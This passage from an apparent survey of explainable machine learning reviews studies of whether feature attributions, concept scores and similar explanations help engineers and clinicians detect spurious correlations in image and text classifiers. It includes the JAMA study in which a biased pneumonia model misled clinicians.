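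People who can see many cases together may not need feature attributions. In *Clarify*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2024) showed 26 non-experts an image classifier's right and wrong predictions for one class side by side. The participants described in a few words what the wrong ones had in common, such as "red" when a classifier failed on red squares. Another model then found the images that matched the description, and the system changed their weight in retraining. Accuracy on the group of images the classifier had handled worst rose by 17.1 percent on average. In a case study on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, one expert found 31 groups of difficult images, and retraining raised average worst-case accuracy across them from 21.1 to 28.7 percent. But this method needs labelled examples on which the classifier fails, and a developer who has only Chicago reviews has few honest reviews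 that use the city as a comparison.

Finally, the researchers could test the edits on the religion web pages. Participants did not need these pages to choose sensible deletions, but without them nobody could have known that the deletions helped, because FIND's edits appeared to make the model worse on the original messages.

A person with one case to decide has almost none of this. For the ten wolf and husky photographs, five of each, the classifier answered "wolf" five times, always because of snow, and was right four times. Someone who overruled those five answers because they relied on snow would correct one mistake and create four. For a developer, the reliance on snow is a good reason to withhold the classifier, even though most of its answers were right.

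### Edits that do not help

People can also remove features without improving the model. Wu, Weld and Heer (2019), in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, asked 25 researchers and students with some machine learning knowledge to improve a model that judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. Each person considered 56 words in turn and saw example phrases and the model's F1 with and without the word, measured on 100 development reviews not used for training. Participants removed 28 words on average. F1 on the development reviews rose from 0.767 to 0.807, but on 2,500 separate test reviews it went from 0.774 to 0.763, a change too small to distinguish from no effect.

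Their edits had overfitted to the 100 reviews. Testing each edit on held-out data therefore doesn't prevent overfitting if people repeatedly use the same small set to decide what to edit next. The final check requires a second held-out set.

The result does not contradict the newsgroup experiments. Wu and colleagues had picked the 56 words that best separated positive from negative training reviews, so many were probably worth keeping. The test reviews also came from the same kind of source as the training reviews, so removing a pattern that fails elsewhere would not have visibly improved the results. The newsgroup classifier had obviously irrelevant features, and removing them would improve its test results. Five of the 15 studies in Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's survey used the newsgroup collection, so the evidence for this kind of debugging depends heavily on data known for obvious faults.

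### The quality of people's corrections

Four of the 15 studies in the survey simulated feedback instead of collecting it from people, which leaves out human fatigue and mistakes. The order in which people see a model's errors may also affect how they correct it. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 713 people in two experiments. Participants saw blurred photographs of faces, each with a box that supposedly marked what an image classifier had relied on. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it onto the face.

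The order in which errors appeared made little difference. Participants who saw most of the errors early in a session agreed slightly less with wrong boxes on difficult images. Concentrating the errors in one of two sessions did not affect agreement in the second session. On average, participants' boxes covered 76 percent of the face in the first experiment and 78 percent in the second. When the original box was wrong, which is when a correction matters, their boxes covered 69 percent in both experiments.

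The classifier was fictitious, so Pesenti and colleagues could not test whether these corrections would improve a model. The task was also easy in that everyone knows what a face looks like. People who give good feedback about where a face is may not give good feedback about which words suggest that someone is lying.

Making corrections can also change how people see a model. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) reports three experiments with simulated systems that never learned from the feedback. People who adjusted boxes around objects in photographs trusted the system less, and thought it less accurate, than people who only marked its answers right or wrong. Adjusting the list of words that identified a text's topic had no such effect. In the text experiments, participants thought the system was becoming more accurate,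 although its accuracy never changed. People's impression that their corrections are improving a model is therefore poor evidence of improvement.

### Useful words that look irrelevant

The word "Posting" is as irrelevant as it looks, but other words that look just as irrelevant carry real information. People invited to delete whatever seems odd may delete those words too.

Qu and colleagues measured this risk in their experiment on puzzling words in product reviews. Participants judged which kind of review each word signalled and whether an AI system should treat it as strong evidence. The right answer to the second question was always yes, because the researchers had chosen only words whose removal made their classifier significantly worse. Without further explanation, participants identified the right kind of review half of the time, as they would by guessing. In only a quarter of cases,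 they identified the right kind of review and also said that the system should use the word.

People may remove such words even when performance figures favor keeping them. In a separate experiment, Wu and colleagues showed 100 crowd workers invented scores for a model with and without each word. How positive or negative the word sounded influenced the workers' decisions more than three times as strongly as the scores did.

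This kind of debugging would probably remove "Chicago". The word sounds neither honest nor dishonest, so a worker looking at a cloud of phrases containing it would have good reason to answer "could be either". Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni consider deceptive reviews unsuitable for debugging by lay people, because lay people are bad at identifying them. They generally recommend pooling several people's answers, but that would not help much here, since most people would find the word odd for the same reason.

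Testing the model without the word would not alert the developer to the wider habit of naming the hotel's city either. Accuracy would probably fall on Chicago reviews and hardly change on New York reviews, where the word is rare.

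## Searching for an unknown fault in an image classifier

A fault in an image classifier can be harder to recognise than an irrelevant word such as "Posting", because it may involve a feature nobody would think to name, such as a slight blur behind the subject. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagine an engineer who receives a finished model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays. Nobody has told her that the model relies on a tag that a hospital adds to its images. The researchers tested whether explanations would help her discover this.

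In earlier work, researchers had used explanations to show that models relied on irrelevant features, as when the wolf detector relied on snow, but people in several user studies struggled to find such faults. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that the successful demonstrations often involved faults the researchers already knew about or suspected.

### Birds on sky and dogs on bamboo

Three of the four researchers had already tested a fault that is easy to see. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) pasted every bird in the training photographs onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. A classifier trained on these images was 97 percent accurate at telling empty skies from empty bamboo forests, so it had learned the backgrounds.

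They then used 15 feature attribution methods to produce heatmaps, which colour each pixel by its weight in the prediction. They compared the heatmaps with reference maps that marked only the background, using structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. With the more lenient of two reference maps, all 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98, so the heatmaps marked the background.

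Next, 54 people acted as quality testers at a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. They saw photographs, predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. The heatmaps came from one of three methods. The median ratings by method were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model and 2, 2 and 3 for one that relied on backgrounds. For all three methods, most participants said that the background model's heatmap did not highlight what they expected, but some still recommended the model.

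They more firmly rejected a model trained on wrong labels, with medians of 1, 2 and 1, and most said they had judged it by its predictions. The heatmaps could hardly have helped them, because heatmaps of mislabelled images looked much the same whether the model had learned the wrong label or the right one. The background fault is less likely to show in the predictions, which can stay correct as long as the backgrounds match those in training.

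A median of 2 is still a warning, so heatmaps may well help when the fault is as conspicuous as a bamboo forest. But the study had no group that saw predictions without heatmaps, so it cannot show how much the heatmaps contributed.

### Planting a tag, a stripe and a blur

In 2022 Adebayo and colleagues used three tasks: estimating a child's stage of growth from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and naming a dog's breed. To make each faulty model, they added an irrelevant signal to the training images of one class. The signal was a small hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared on images of children who had not reached puberty.

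A model may ignore a signal even if it could have used it. To check, the researchers defined a spurious score. Let x be an image without the signal, s(x) the same image with the signal added, f the model's predicted class, and j the class that had the signal in training. The score is

spurious score = P( f(s(x)) = j | f(x) ≠ j )

The score is the share of images that switch to class j when someone adds the signal, among images that the model had put in another class. Suppose the model assigns 160 untagged hand X-rays to classes other than pre-puberty. If adding the tag moves 140 of them to pre-puberty, the score is 140/160, or 0.875.

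The researchers called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85 for any of the three signals, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and every class. Models between these limits are neither, which separates the two groups clearly but restricts the comparison to extreme faults. A fake-review detector could depend heavily on "Chicago" and still score well below 0.85, because the word changes the labels of borderline reviews only.

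The engineer cannot calculate this score because she does not know which signal to add, whereas the researchers know because they planted it. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) proposes a shared collection of such datasets and faulty models, but cautions that results from current tests might not apply to real debugging.

### Known faults, unknown faults and false alarms

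Besides heatmaps, Adebayo and colleagues tested two other kinds of explanation. A concept method called TCAV measures how much a class depends on a feature that the user chooses. To test for tags, the user collects images with tags and trains a linear classifier to separate them from other images, using the activations inside one layer of the network. The classifier's weights give a direction v that stands for "tag". If h is the layer's activations for an image and f(h) is now the model's score for a class, then

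sensitivity = ∇f(h) · v

This is the rate at which the class score rises as the activations move in the tag direction. The third kind of explanation, training point ranking, lists the training images that most affect the model's error on a given test image.

The researchers compared explanations in three ways.

| Measure | What it compares | Meaning of a high value |
|---|---|---|
| Known fault | the faulty model's explanation of an image with the signal, and an ideal one that marks only the signal | the method reveals the signal |
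| Unknown fault | the faulty and the sound model's explanations of an image without the signal | the method gives no hint of the fault |
| False alarm | the faulty and the sound model's explanations of an image with the signal | the method may cast suspicion on a sound model |

They used structural similarity again for heatmaps, treating 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. These are the average scores for the hand X-rays.

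| Heatmap method | Tag: known | Tag: unknown | Tag: false alarm | Blur: known | Blur: unknown | Blur: false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

All four methods marked the tag when it was in the image, and they tended to do so even when the model ignored it. None marked the blur reliably. Guided Backprop scored best on a known tag but worst on false alarms. This fits a 2020 finding that several methods of its type produce nearly the same heatmap even if the later layers of the network change. A method that highlights any conspicuous object will mark a tag whether or not the model uses it.

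The scores for an unknown tag are harder to interpret. Three are below 0.4, so the faulty model's heatmaps differ considerably from the sound model's even on images without a tag. This is promising by the researchers' own definition, yet they conclude that the heatmaps give no sign of an unknown tag. They may be right for another reason, because the engineer has no sound model to compare hers with. Even if she had one, some difference would be normal, because two sound models can produce different heatmaps if training starts from different random weights.

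This measure also assumes that she sees only images without the tag. If her test images come from the same source as the training data, many will have the tag. Even then, she must open an image from the right class, ask for the explanation of that class and realise that the highlighted tag is a problem.

TCAV detected a known tag or stripe without raising false alarms, but it failed to detect the blur. It also missed every signal the user did not think to test. When the researchers tested only anatomical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the results were similar for the faulty and the sound model. A related method avoids the need to guess by using segments of the images as candidate concepts. It detected the tag in only 25 percent of the images tried and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

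Training point ranking could even make a faulty model seem sound. One common check is whether the most influential training images belong to the same class as the test image. If a model relies on the tag, the images ranked highest for a tagged test image will tend to be other tagged images, all from the same class, so the model passes the check because of its fault.

### Informed and uninformed participants

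The researchers then asked 200 people to assess dog-breed classifiers. Fifty-one were machine learning researchers or practitioners, 50 others knew the subject well, and 99 knew little or nothing about it. The researchers told a randomly chosen group that the model might rely on spurious signals and named the possible ones. They told the others nothing about these signals. Participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores, influential training images or predictions alone, and rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend the model for use. These are the median ratings.

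| Explanation | Sound model, uninformed | Sound model, informed | Faulty model, uninformed | Faulty model, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods was effective for uninformed participants, because no group clearly rejected the faulty model. This is a fair conclusion about whether the explanations would have kept the model out of use, but they did have an effect. All three kinds lowered the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3, which the researchers mark as statistically significant. With training images, the sound model's median was also 3, so those participants may simply have become more doubtful. Heatmaps and TCAV left a one-point gap between the sound and the faulty model, but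 a rating of 3 is neutral and would hardly stop a company from using the model.

Among informed participants, only those with TCAV scores rejected the faulty model, and only when the signal was visible. Informed participants who saw only the predictions gave the faulty model a 4, so the warning alone did not help. TCAV probably helped more because it scores named features. Someone who has heard that tags may be a problem can look up the score for tags, whereas someone with a heatmap has to judge whether the marked patch matters.

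The faults were artificial and half the participants knew little about machine learning, so the study is weak evidence about whether explanations would help an experienced engineer with several days to spend on a model. It is better evidence on the narrower question of whether explanations make an unexpected fault obvious to someone who looks at them.

### Information that people cannot see

In a reply later that year, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, asked whether explanations contain any trace of an unknown fault, even if people miss it. They replaced the person with a second classifier. For each of three planted signals (a small square, a stripe and random noise), they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound models to recognise simple computer-generated shapes. The second classifier learned from the explanations of 70 models of each kind, then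 labelled explanations from the other 60 models as faulty or sound. Its accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, where guessing would give 0.5.

The score has a basis in information theory. If the second classifier were perfect, its average error in bits (its cross-entropy loss) would be

loss = 1 − D

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far the two sets of explanations differ. If the sets are indistinguishable, D is 0 and the loss is one bit, the same as guessing a coin toss. If they never overlap, D is 1 and the loss is zero. Real classifiers fall short of this ideal, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead. An advantage over the earlier measures is that 0.5 has the same meaning for every kind of explanation. On structural similarity, even heatmaps of pure noise can score above 0.95.

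The table gives the range of scores across the three signals on two collections of shapes.

| Explanation | dSprites | 3dshapes |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 0.72–0.83 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Influential training images | 0.80–0.89 | 0.68–0.87 |
| Concepts | 0.71–0.74 | 0.57–0.72 |

All the explanations carried some information about the fault. On 3dshapes, heatmaps identified faulty models almost perfectly, even on images without the planted signal, from a class unrelated to it. But Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those heatmaps that would show a person the model was faulty.

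A rough calculation shows how this is possible. Suppose the fault makes each pixel of a heatmap slightly brighter on average, by a tenth of the pixel's normal random variation. Nobody could see that in any one pixel. But a heatmap of 64 by 64 pixels has 4,096 of them, and if they vary independently, the difference in their total, measured in standard deviations, is

√4096 × 0.1 = 6.4

A classifier that added up the pixels would then be right more than 99.9 percent of the time. Real pixels do not vary independently, and the true differences are probably more complicated, but a computer can combine thousands of tiny differences and the eye cannot.

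The second classifier also had 140 models already labelled as faulty or sound, which the engineer lacks. It wasn't given the signal's location, but all its faulty examples had the same planted signal as the models in the test. An engineer who could train 70 models with the right fault would already know what to look for. To find a fault she doesn't know about, a classifier would have to learn from other faults.

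Concept methods come last in this comparison, although in the other study a concept method was the only one that led informed participants to reject a faulty model. The two studies used different concept methods and images, so the contrast is only suggestive. But it makes sense that scores for a few named concepts would hold less information than a heatmap and still be easier to use.

### Data scientists and SHAP plots

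Professional experience might make up for some of this. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company look for problems in a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The model used a table of census records, so participants did not have to interpret images. Some used SHAP to explain a complex model. Others used a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature and so can be read directly.

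The researchers had built in six common problems. In one, they replaced the age of 10 percent of the high earners with 38, the average age, so the model learned that 38-year-olds are especially likely to have high incomes. They asked participants directly about the relationship between age and income, and gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. Four of the 11 participants noticed the problem. One looked at the spike and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

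On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems. Most of their successes came from two questions that depended more on general knowledge: whether a model built on 1994 data would still work, and whether 20 errors are enough to show how to improve it. The other four problems came from changes the researchers had made to the features, and participants found them in 11 of 44 attempts. Participants still rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

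Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw plots with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were not significantly less willing to deploy it or more likely to mention a suspicion. Across both groups, only about a third rated the model's readiness as neutral or low. At most 6 percent could accurately describe what the scores on any of the plots meant. People with more experience read the plots better and were more cautious about using the model.

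These participants went wrong even though the spike at age 38 was visible on the screen. One survey participant asked what was happening with people of that age, but others treated the plot as a finding about incomes rather than a possible mistake in the data.

### A woodpecker and a cactus

Engineers did better with a richer set of explanations in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification* (Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues, 2022). Eighteen machine learning practitioners each had an hour with a classifier of ten bird species. Every training photograph of a gila woodpecker contained a cactus, and no other training photograph did. Some test photographs of woodpeckers had no cactus, so this fault caused visible errors. The model also recognised hooded mergansers by the water around them. The test photographs of mergansers had water too, so the model classified them correctly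 despite this fault.

Participants could look at heatmaps of single photographs and at summaries of the whole dataset. To make the summaries, crowd workers described what the heatmaps highlighted, and software counted how often each description went with each species. The interface could therefore list "cactus" or "water" as an important feature without an engineer having to suspect it first. This removes one weakness of TCAV, but only for faults that a heatmap marks and a crowd worker can name, which probably excludes a blurred background.

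About two thirds of the participants identified faults. The average was 3.5 faults with a suitable correction, and the best participants found up to seven. Five participants quickly became suspicious of features such as cactus and water when they read the summaries. The average reflects some help from the researchers, who discussed four specific failures with each participant after a period of free exploration. The study also had no comparison group without explanations.

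Participants mostly began with the model's errors and tried to explain them. They did not think to look for faults behind correct predictions unless the researchers prompted them, though some found one while investigating something else. Some assumed that whatever a heatmap highlighted in a correctly classified photograph must be a good feature. One participant decided from a few images that the model relied too much on colour, then looked only for more examples.

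An engineer who investigates only errors would have little reason to examine "Chicago", which mostly leads to correct predictions on reviews of Chicago hotels.

### Grouping heatmaps and editing images

Some newer methods try to find such faults without relying on an engineer's hunch. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared five ways of correcting a faulty image classifier in nine tests, using five datasets, four of them in two versions. In eight of the tests, the training and validation data had only 1,000 images, few of which broke the spurious pattern. One task was to detect cancer in tissue images from two hospitals whose images differed in colour. In the harder version, colour matched the diagnosis in 98 percent of the images. The uncorrected model was 99 percent accurate on validation images but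 only 55.3 percent on a test set in which colour and diagnosis were unrelated.

Four of the five correction methods need to know which images contain the misleading feature. To find out, Delzer and Bender used SpRAy, which computes a heatmap for every image and groups similar heatmaps. A person then looks at the groups and decides whether any reflects a bad reason. In four of the nine tests, SpRAy did not produce usable groups. For some other datasets, it produced them only after extensive adjustment, and Delzer and Bender doubt that someone who did not already know about the feature could have got usable groups. The engineer's original difficulty therefore remains, although she can now examine groups of heatmaps instead of single ones.

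Most corrections helped when they used the correct labels for the misleading feature. The table shows some of the results as average group accuracy, which is the mean of the model's accuracy on four groups of images. There is one group for each combination of class and misleading feature, so rare combinations count as much as common ones.

| Task and misleading feature | Uncorrected | Group DRO | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
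|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling; watermark (both classes affected) | 51.3 | 56.3 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Cancer; colour (both classes affected) | 55.3 | 72.6 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Cancer; colour (one class affected) | 75.4 | 81.0 | 75.1 | 75.4 |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles; size | 72.5 | 79.2 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

Group DRO does not use explanations. It gives more weight in training to the groups on which the model does worst. RR-ClArC uses a concept direction, much as TCAV does, and adds a penalty proportional to the square of the model's sensitivity to the misleading feature:

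total loss = classification loss + λ · (sensitivity)²

A larger λ makes training suppress the feature more strongly, at some risk to accuracy.

CFKD had the highest average group accuracy in six of the nine tests, and it doesn't need labels for the misleading feature. It uses a generative model to make a small, realistic change to a photograph that changes the classifier's prediction. If the classifier relies on a watermark, the edit may darken the watermark without changing the mouth, and the prediction switches from "not smiling" to "smiling". When a teacher confirms that the person still isn't smiling, CFKD adds the edited photograph to the training data with its original label, which weakens the link between watermarks and smiles.

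The teacher only has to recognise a smile and never has to suspect the watermark. That is much easier than the engineer's job, and it may matter more than the differences in accuracy. But the teacher in these experiments was another model, trained on data without the spurious pattern, and human teachers may be less reliable. Bender also helped to develop CFKD. The rarest groups had only two validation images each, so choosing the best settings depended partly on luck, and CFKD brought no improvement in one of the cancer tests.

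It also requires someone who can label the edited cases. Most people can do this for smiles, and a pathologist might do it for tissue. The true label of a hotel review depends on whether its author stayed at the hotel. An edited review has no such author, so a teacher would have no true label to give it.

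## Clinicians and lay users shown a biased model

An engineer who inspects a model expects to find faults, but a doctor who receives a prediction from the same model is trying to diagnose a patient. To avoid harm from a faulty model, the doctor has to notice that the explanation is odd, infer that the model is faulty and correct the decision, all while doing other work. A doctor can succeed at one step and fail at the next. For example, a doctor may see that a heatmap marks the collarbones but take it for a quirk of the display, or may decide that the model is unreliable but still be swayed by its prediction.

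### Hospital markings in chest X-rays

When technicians take a chest X-ray, they often place a small metal token in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. Both the tokens and the patients differ between hospitals. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2 percent had a pneumonia label, and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2 percent did. A neural network trained to identify the hospital was correct for more than 99.9 percent of the X-rays from each. The token was a strong clue, but most other parts of the image also indicated the hospital.

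A pneumonia detector can therefore do well on these X-rays without looking at the lungs. Zech and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that a random X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than a random one without it, counting ties as half. Suppose a model gives every Mount Sinai X-ray the same high score and every NIH one the same low score. By the published rates, about 92 percent of the pneumonia cases in the test set came from Mount Sinai, and about 80 percent of the other X-rays came from the NIH. This gives

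AUC = 0.92 × 0.80 + ½ (0.92 × 0.20 + 0.08 × 0.80) ≈ 0.86

which matches the 0.861 that the researchers calculated for such a model. A perfect detector would score 1 and a guess 0.5.

To test whether their networks used this shortcut, they varied the pneumonia rate at each hospital in the training data. With equal rates, the AUC was 0.739 on new X-rays from the two hospitals and 0.732 on X-rays from Indiana University. When nearly all the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, the AUC rose to 0.899 on X-rays from the two hospitals and fell to 0.641 on the Indiana X-rays, so the networks had evidently used the shortcut.

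DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, traced a similar fault to the markers. Like several published projects, they built detectors with all the COVID-19 images from one collection and all the others from another. Heatmaps often highlighted the side markers, so the researchers swapped markers between a positive and a negative image. A marker typical of the positive collection raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and swapping the markers changed the output more than swapping random patches of the same size. The detector lost half of its performance on X-rays from other hospitals. The researchers could edit the images to test what they suspected from the heatmaps, but a doctor with a patient waiting usually can't.

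### A pneumonia model that looked at age

The US Food and Drug Administration has called for medical AI to show its reasoning as clearly as possible, so that clinicians can review it. In a 2023 randomised study in the medical journal JAMA, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether heatmaps protect clinicians from a biased model. The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 states.

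Each clinician reviewed nine online cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each case included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, clinicians judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were causes. The first two cases had no model predictions, to measure unaided accuracy. The next six included predictions, and the last included advice from a hypothetical colleague. Miliard, in *JAMA research*, reports that three of the six predictions came from a standard model and three from a biased one. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw heatmaps with the predictions and 231 saw only the predictions.

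The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model, which the team trained to predict age but presented as a pneumonia detector. It therefore gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. Its heatmaps highlighted bones, which lose density with age, instead of the lungs. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team considered these explanations obvious and expected clinicians to stop relying on the model, but "This was surprisingly not the case".

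AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives the accuracy in each condition.

| Help | Accuracy (%) | Change from no model |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 73.0 | |
| Standard model | 75.9 | +2.9 |
| Standard model and heatmap | 77.4 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | 61.7 | −11.3 |
| Biased model and heatmap | 63.9 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps did not significantly reduce the harm. Before rounding, they recovered 2.3 of the 11.3 points that the biased model had cost.

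The 2.3-point gain from the heatmaps is uncertain. Each group made about 2,000 judgments with the biased model, since about 230 clinicians each judged three diagnoses in three cases. If these judgments were all independent, the 95 percent confidence interval would run roughly from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 5.3. Judgments by the same clinician or about the same patient are not independent, so the real interval must be wider. The heatmaps may therefore have helped by several points, or not at all. The result is hard to reconcile with the hope that clinicians would see the heatmaps highlight bones and ignore the model, which would have restored all 11.3 points. By the same calculation, the heatmaps' 1.5-point advantage with the standard model could easily be due to chance.

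Most of the harm came from a fall in specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed conditions that patients did not have. In one example from the university, some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it, even though the heatmap lay outside the lungs.

### Where the clinicians may have gone wrong

Diagnostic accuracy measures only whether clinicians corrected the decision. It can't show whether those who accepted a wrong prediction had overlooked the highlighted bones or noticed them without drawing a conclusion.

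There is some reason to suspect the inference. About two thirds of the participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics, and fewer than a third had used a clinical decision support tool before. Someone unaware of such bias might assume that the bones were relevant to the diagnosis. Even a clinician who realised that the bones indicated the patient's age might have thought the model reasonable, because older people get pneumonia more often. The model's fault was that it treated age as almost sufficient evidence of pneumonia, which a heatmap does not show.

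Healthcare Dive reports that the researchers thought clinicians might need to know more about AI or have more practice with explanations, and that text might work better than images. A sentence stating that the prediction depended mainly on the patient's age would spare the clinician from working out why the bones were highlighted, but the clinician would still have to decide how much age should count.

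Participants had a median age of 34, younger than average for the profession, and the online survey did not reproduce the pressures of a ward. An accompanying editorial argued that time pressure would probably make such errors worse. The researchers also noted that other clinicians might understand the explanations better.

Specialist experience seems to help, but it does not fully protect readers from wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists graded mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones.

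### Hiding the wrong predictions

If clinicians fail mainly because they don't recognise bad predictions, hiding those predictions should restore their accuracy. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians and the same three illnesses, without explanations. The researchers already knew the diagnoses, so they could hide every wrong prediction. They also hid a few correct ones to imitate an imperfect filter, and these made up about 11 percent of the hidden predictions. Clinicians saw a message that the model deferred to them in place of each hidden prediction.

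The table shows treatment decisions on the conditions for which the filter would hide the prediction, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Condition | Accuracy (%) | Needed treatments missed (%) | Unneeded treatments given (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 62 (47–75) | 31 (22–42) | 40 (18–67) |
| Predictions shown | 50 (36–65) | 41 (31–53) | 55 (28–79) |
| Predictions hidden | 55 (40–69) | 42 (31–53) | 41 (19–68) |

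The intervals are wide because patients and clinicians vary so much, but the fall from 62 to 50 percent is significant after accounting for this variation. Hiding the predictions recovered part of the loss and brought unneeded treatments back to their original level, but clinicians still missed significantly more needed treatments than they did without a model.

By withholding the prediction, the filter spared clinicians from having to notice the error and infer that the prediction was unreliable, but their decisions still did not fully recover. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took a withheld prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the illness, although everyone in that group had confirmed that it was not one. The illnesses for which the model gave a prediction may also have come to mind more easily. Missed treatments rose by only 2 points among clinicians who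 had used decision support before, compared with 13 among the others. That comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group also contained more physicians.

### Unsafe doses on a simulated ward

Physicians did much better in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025). In a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor and an experimenter playing the nurse, 38 intensive-care physicians chose doses of fluids and a drug that raises blood pressure for six patients with sepsis. After choosing each patient's doses, they saw a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system, with four kinds of explanation, and said whether they would stop it if it were about to take effect automatically. Two of the six recommendations were unsafe, with extremely high or low doses.

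Physicians stopped 83 percent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 percent of the safe ones. They either stopped or sought a senior opinion on 92 percent of the unsafe ones. This partly contradicts the JAMA study, since most of these physicians did correct bad advice.

Physicians could reject the dangerous dose without learning anything from an explanation, because the dose itself was alarming and each of them had already chosen another. In the JAMA study, a prediction of pneumonia in an 80-year-old with respiratory failure was plausible, so clinicians had to rely much more on the heatmap to see what was wrong. A physician can also reject a dangerous dose without concluding that the model is generally faulty. The researchers in the dosing study had written the recommendations themselves, so there was no actual model with faults that an explanation could reveal.

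Eye-tracking glasses give some evidence about what the physicians noticed. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, analysed the 19 physicians with usable recordings. They fixated on the AI screen 962 times on average when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe, but nearly all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. They fixated on an explanation 94 times in unsafe cases and 75 times in safe ones, but the difference was not significant.

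Festor and colleagues conclude that this calls into question the use of explanations as protection against unsafe advice. The data are weak evidence on this point, because Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few participants to detect such a difference. Physicians can also look at an explanation without finding it odd. They rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness on average, but their ratings of each kind of explanation did not correlate with how much they had looked at it.

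### Explanations from ordinary models

Other clinical studies have used models without a deliberate bias. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists scored 79.9 percent when shown only the model's predictions and 82.7 percent when also shown explanations, a significant gain. Of the 76, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias in their methods. In one of them, a model's predictions raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans from 82.5 to 87.7 percent. Adding heatmaps raised it to 88.5 percent, but the further gain was not significant. Neither this study nor the melanoma study shows whether explanations expose a faulty model.

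*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026) describes a clinician study that challenges the JAMA result more directly. The researchers varied whether the advice was correct, and clinicians with explanations performed better overall than those without. But overall performance combined accepting correct advice with rejecting incorrect advice, so the gain could have come mostly from accepting correct advice. The study is a reason to doubt that the JAMA result holds for every kind of explanation, but it does not establish that the clinicians recognised a biased model.

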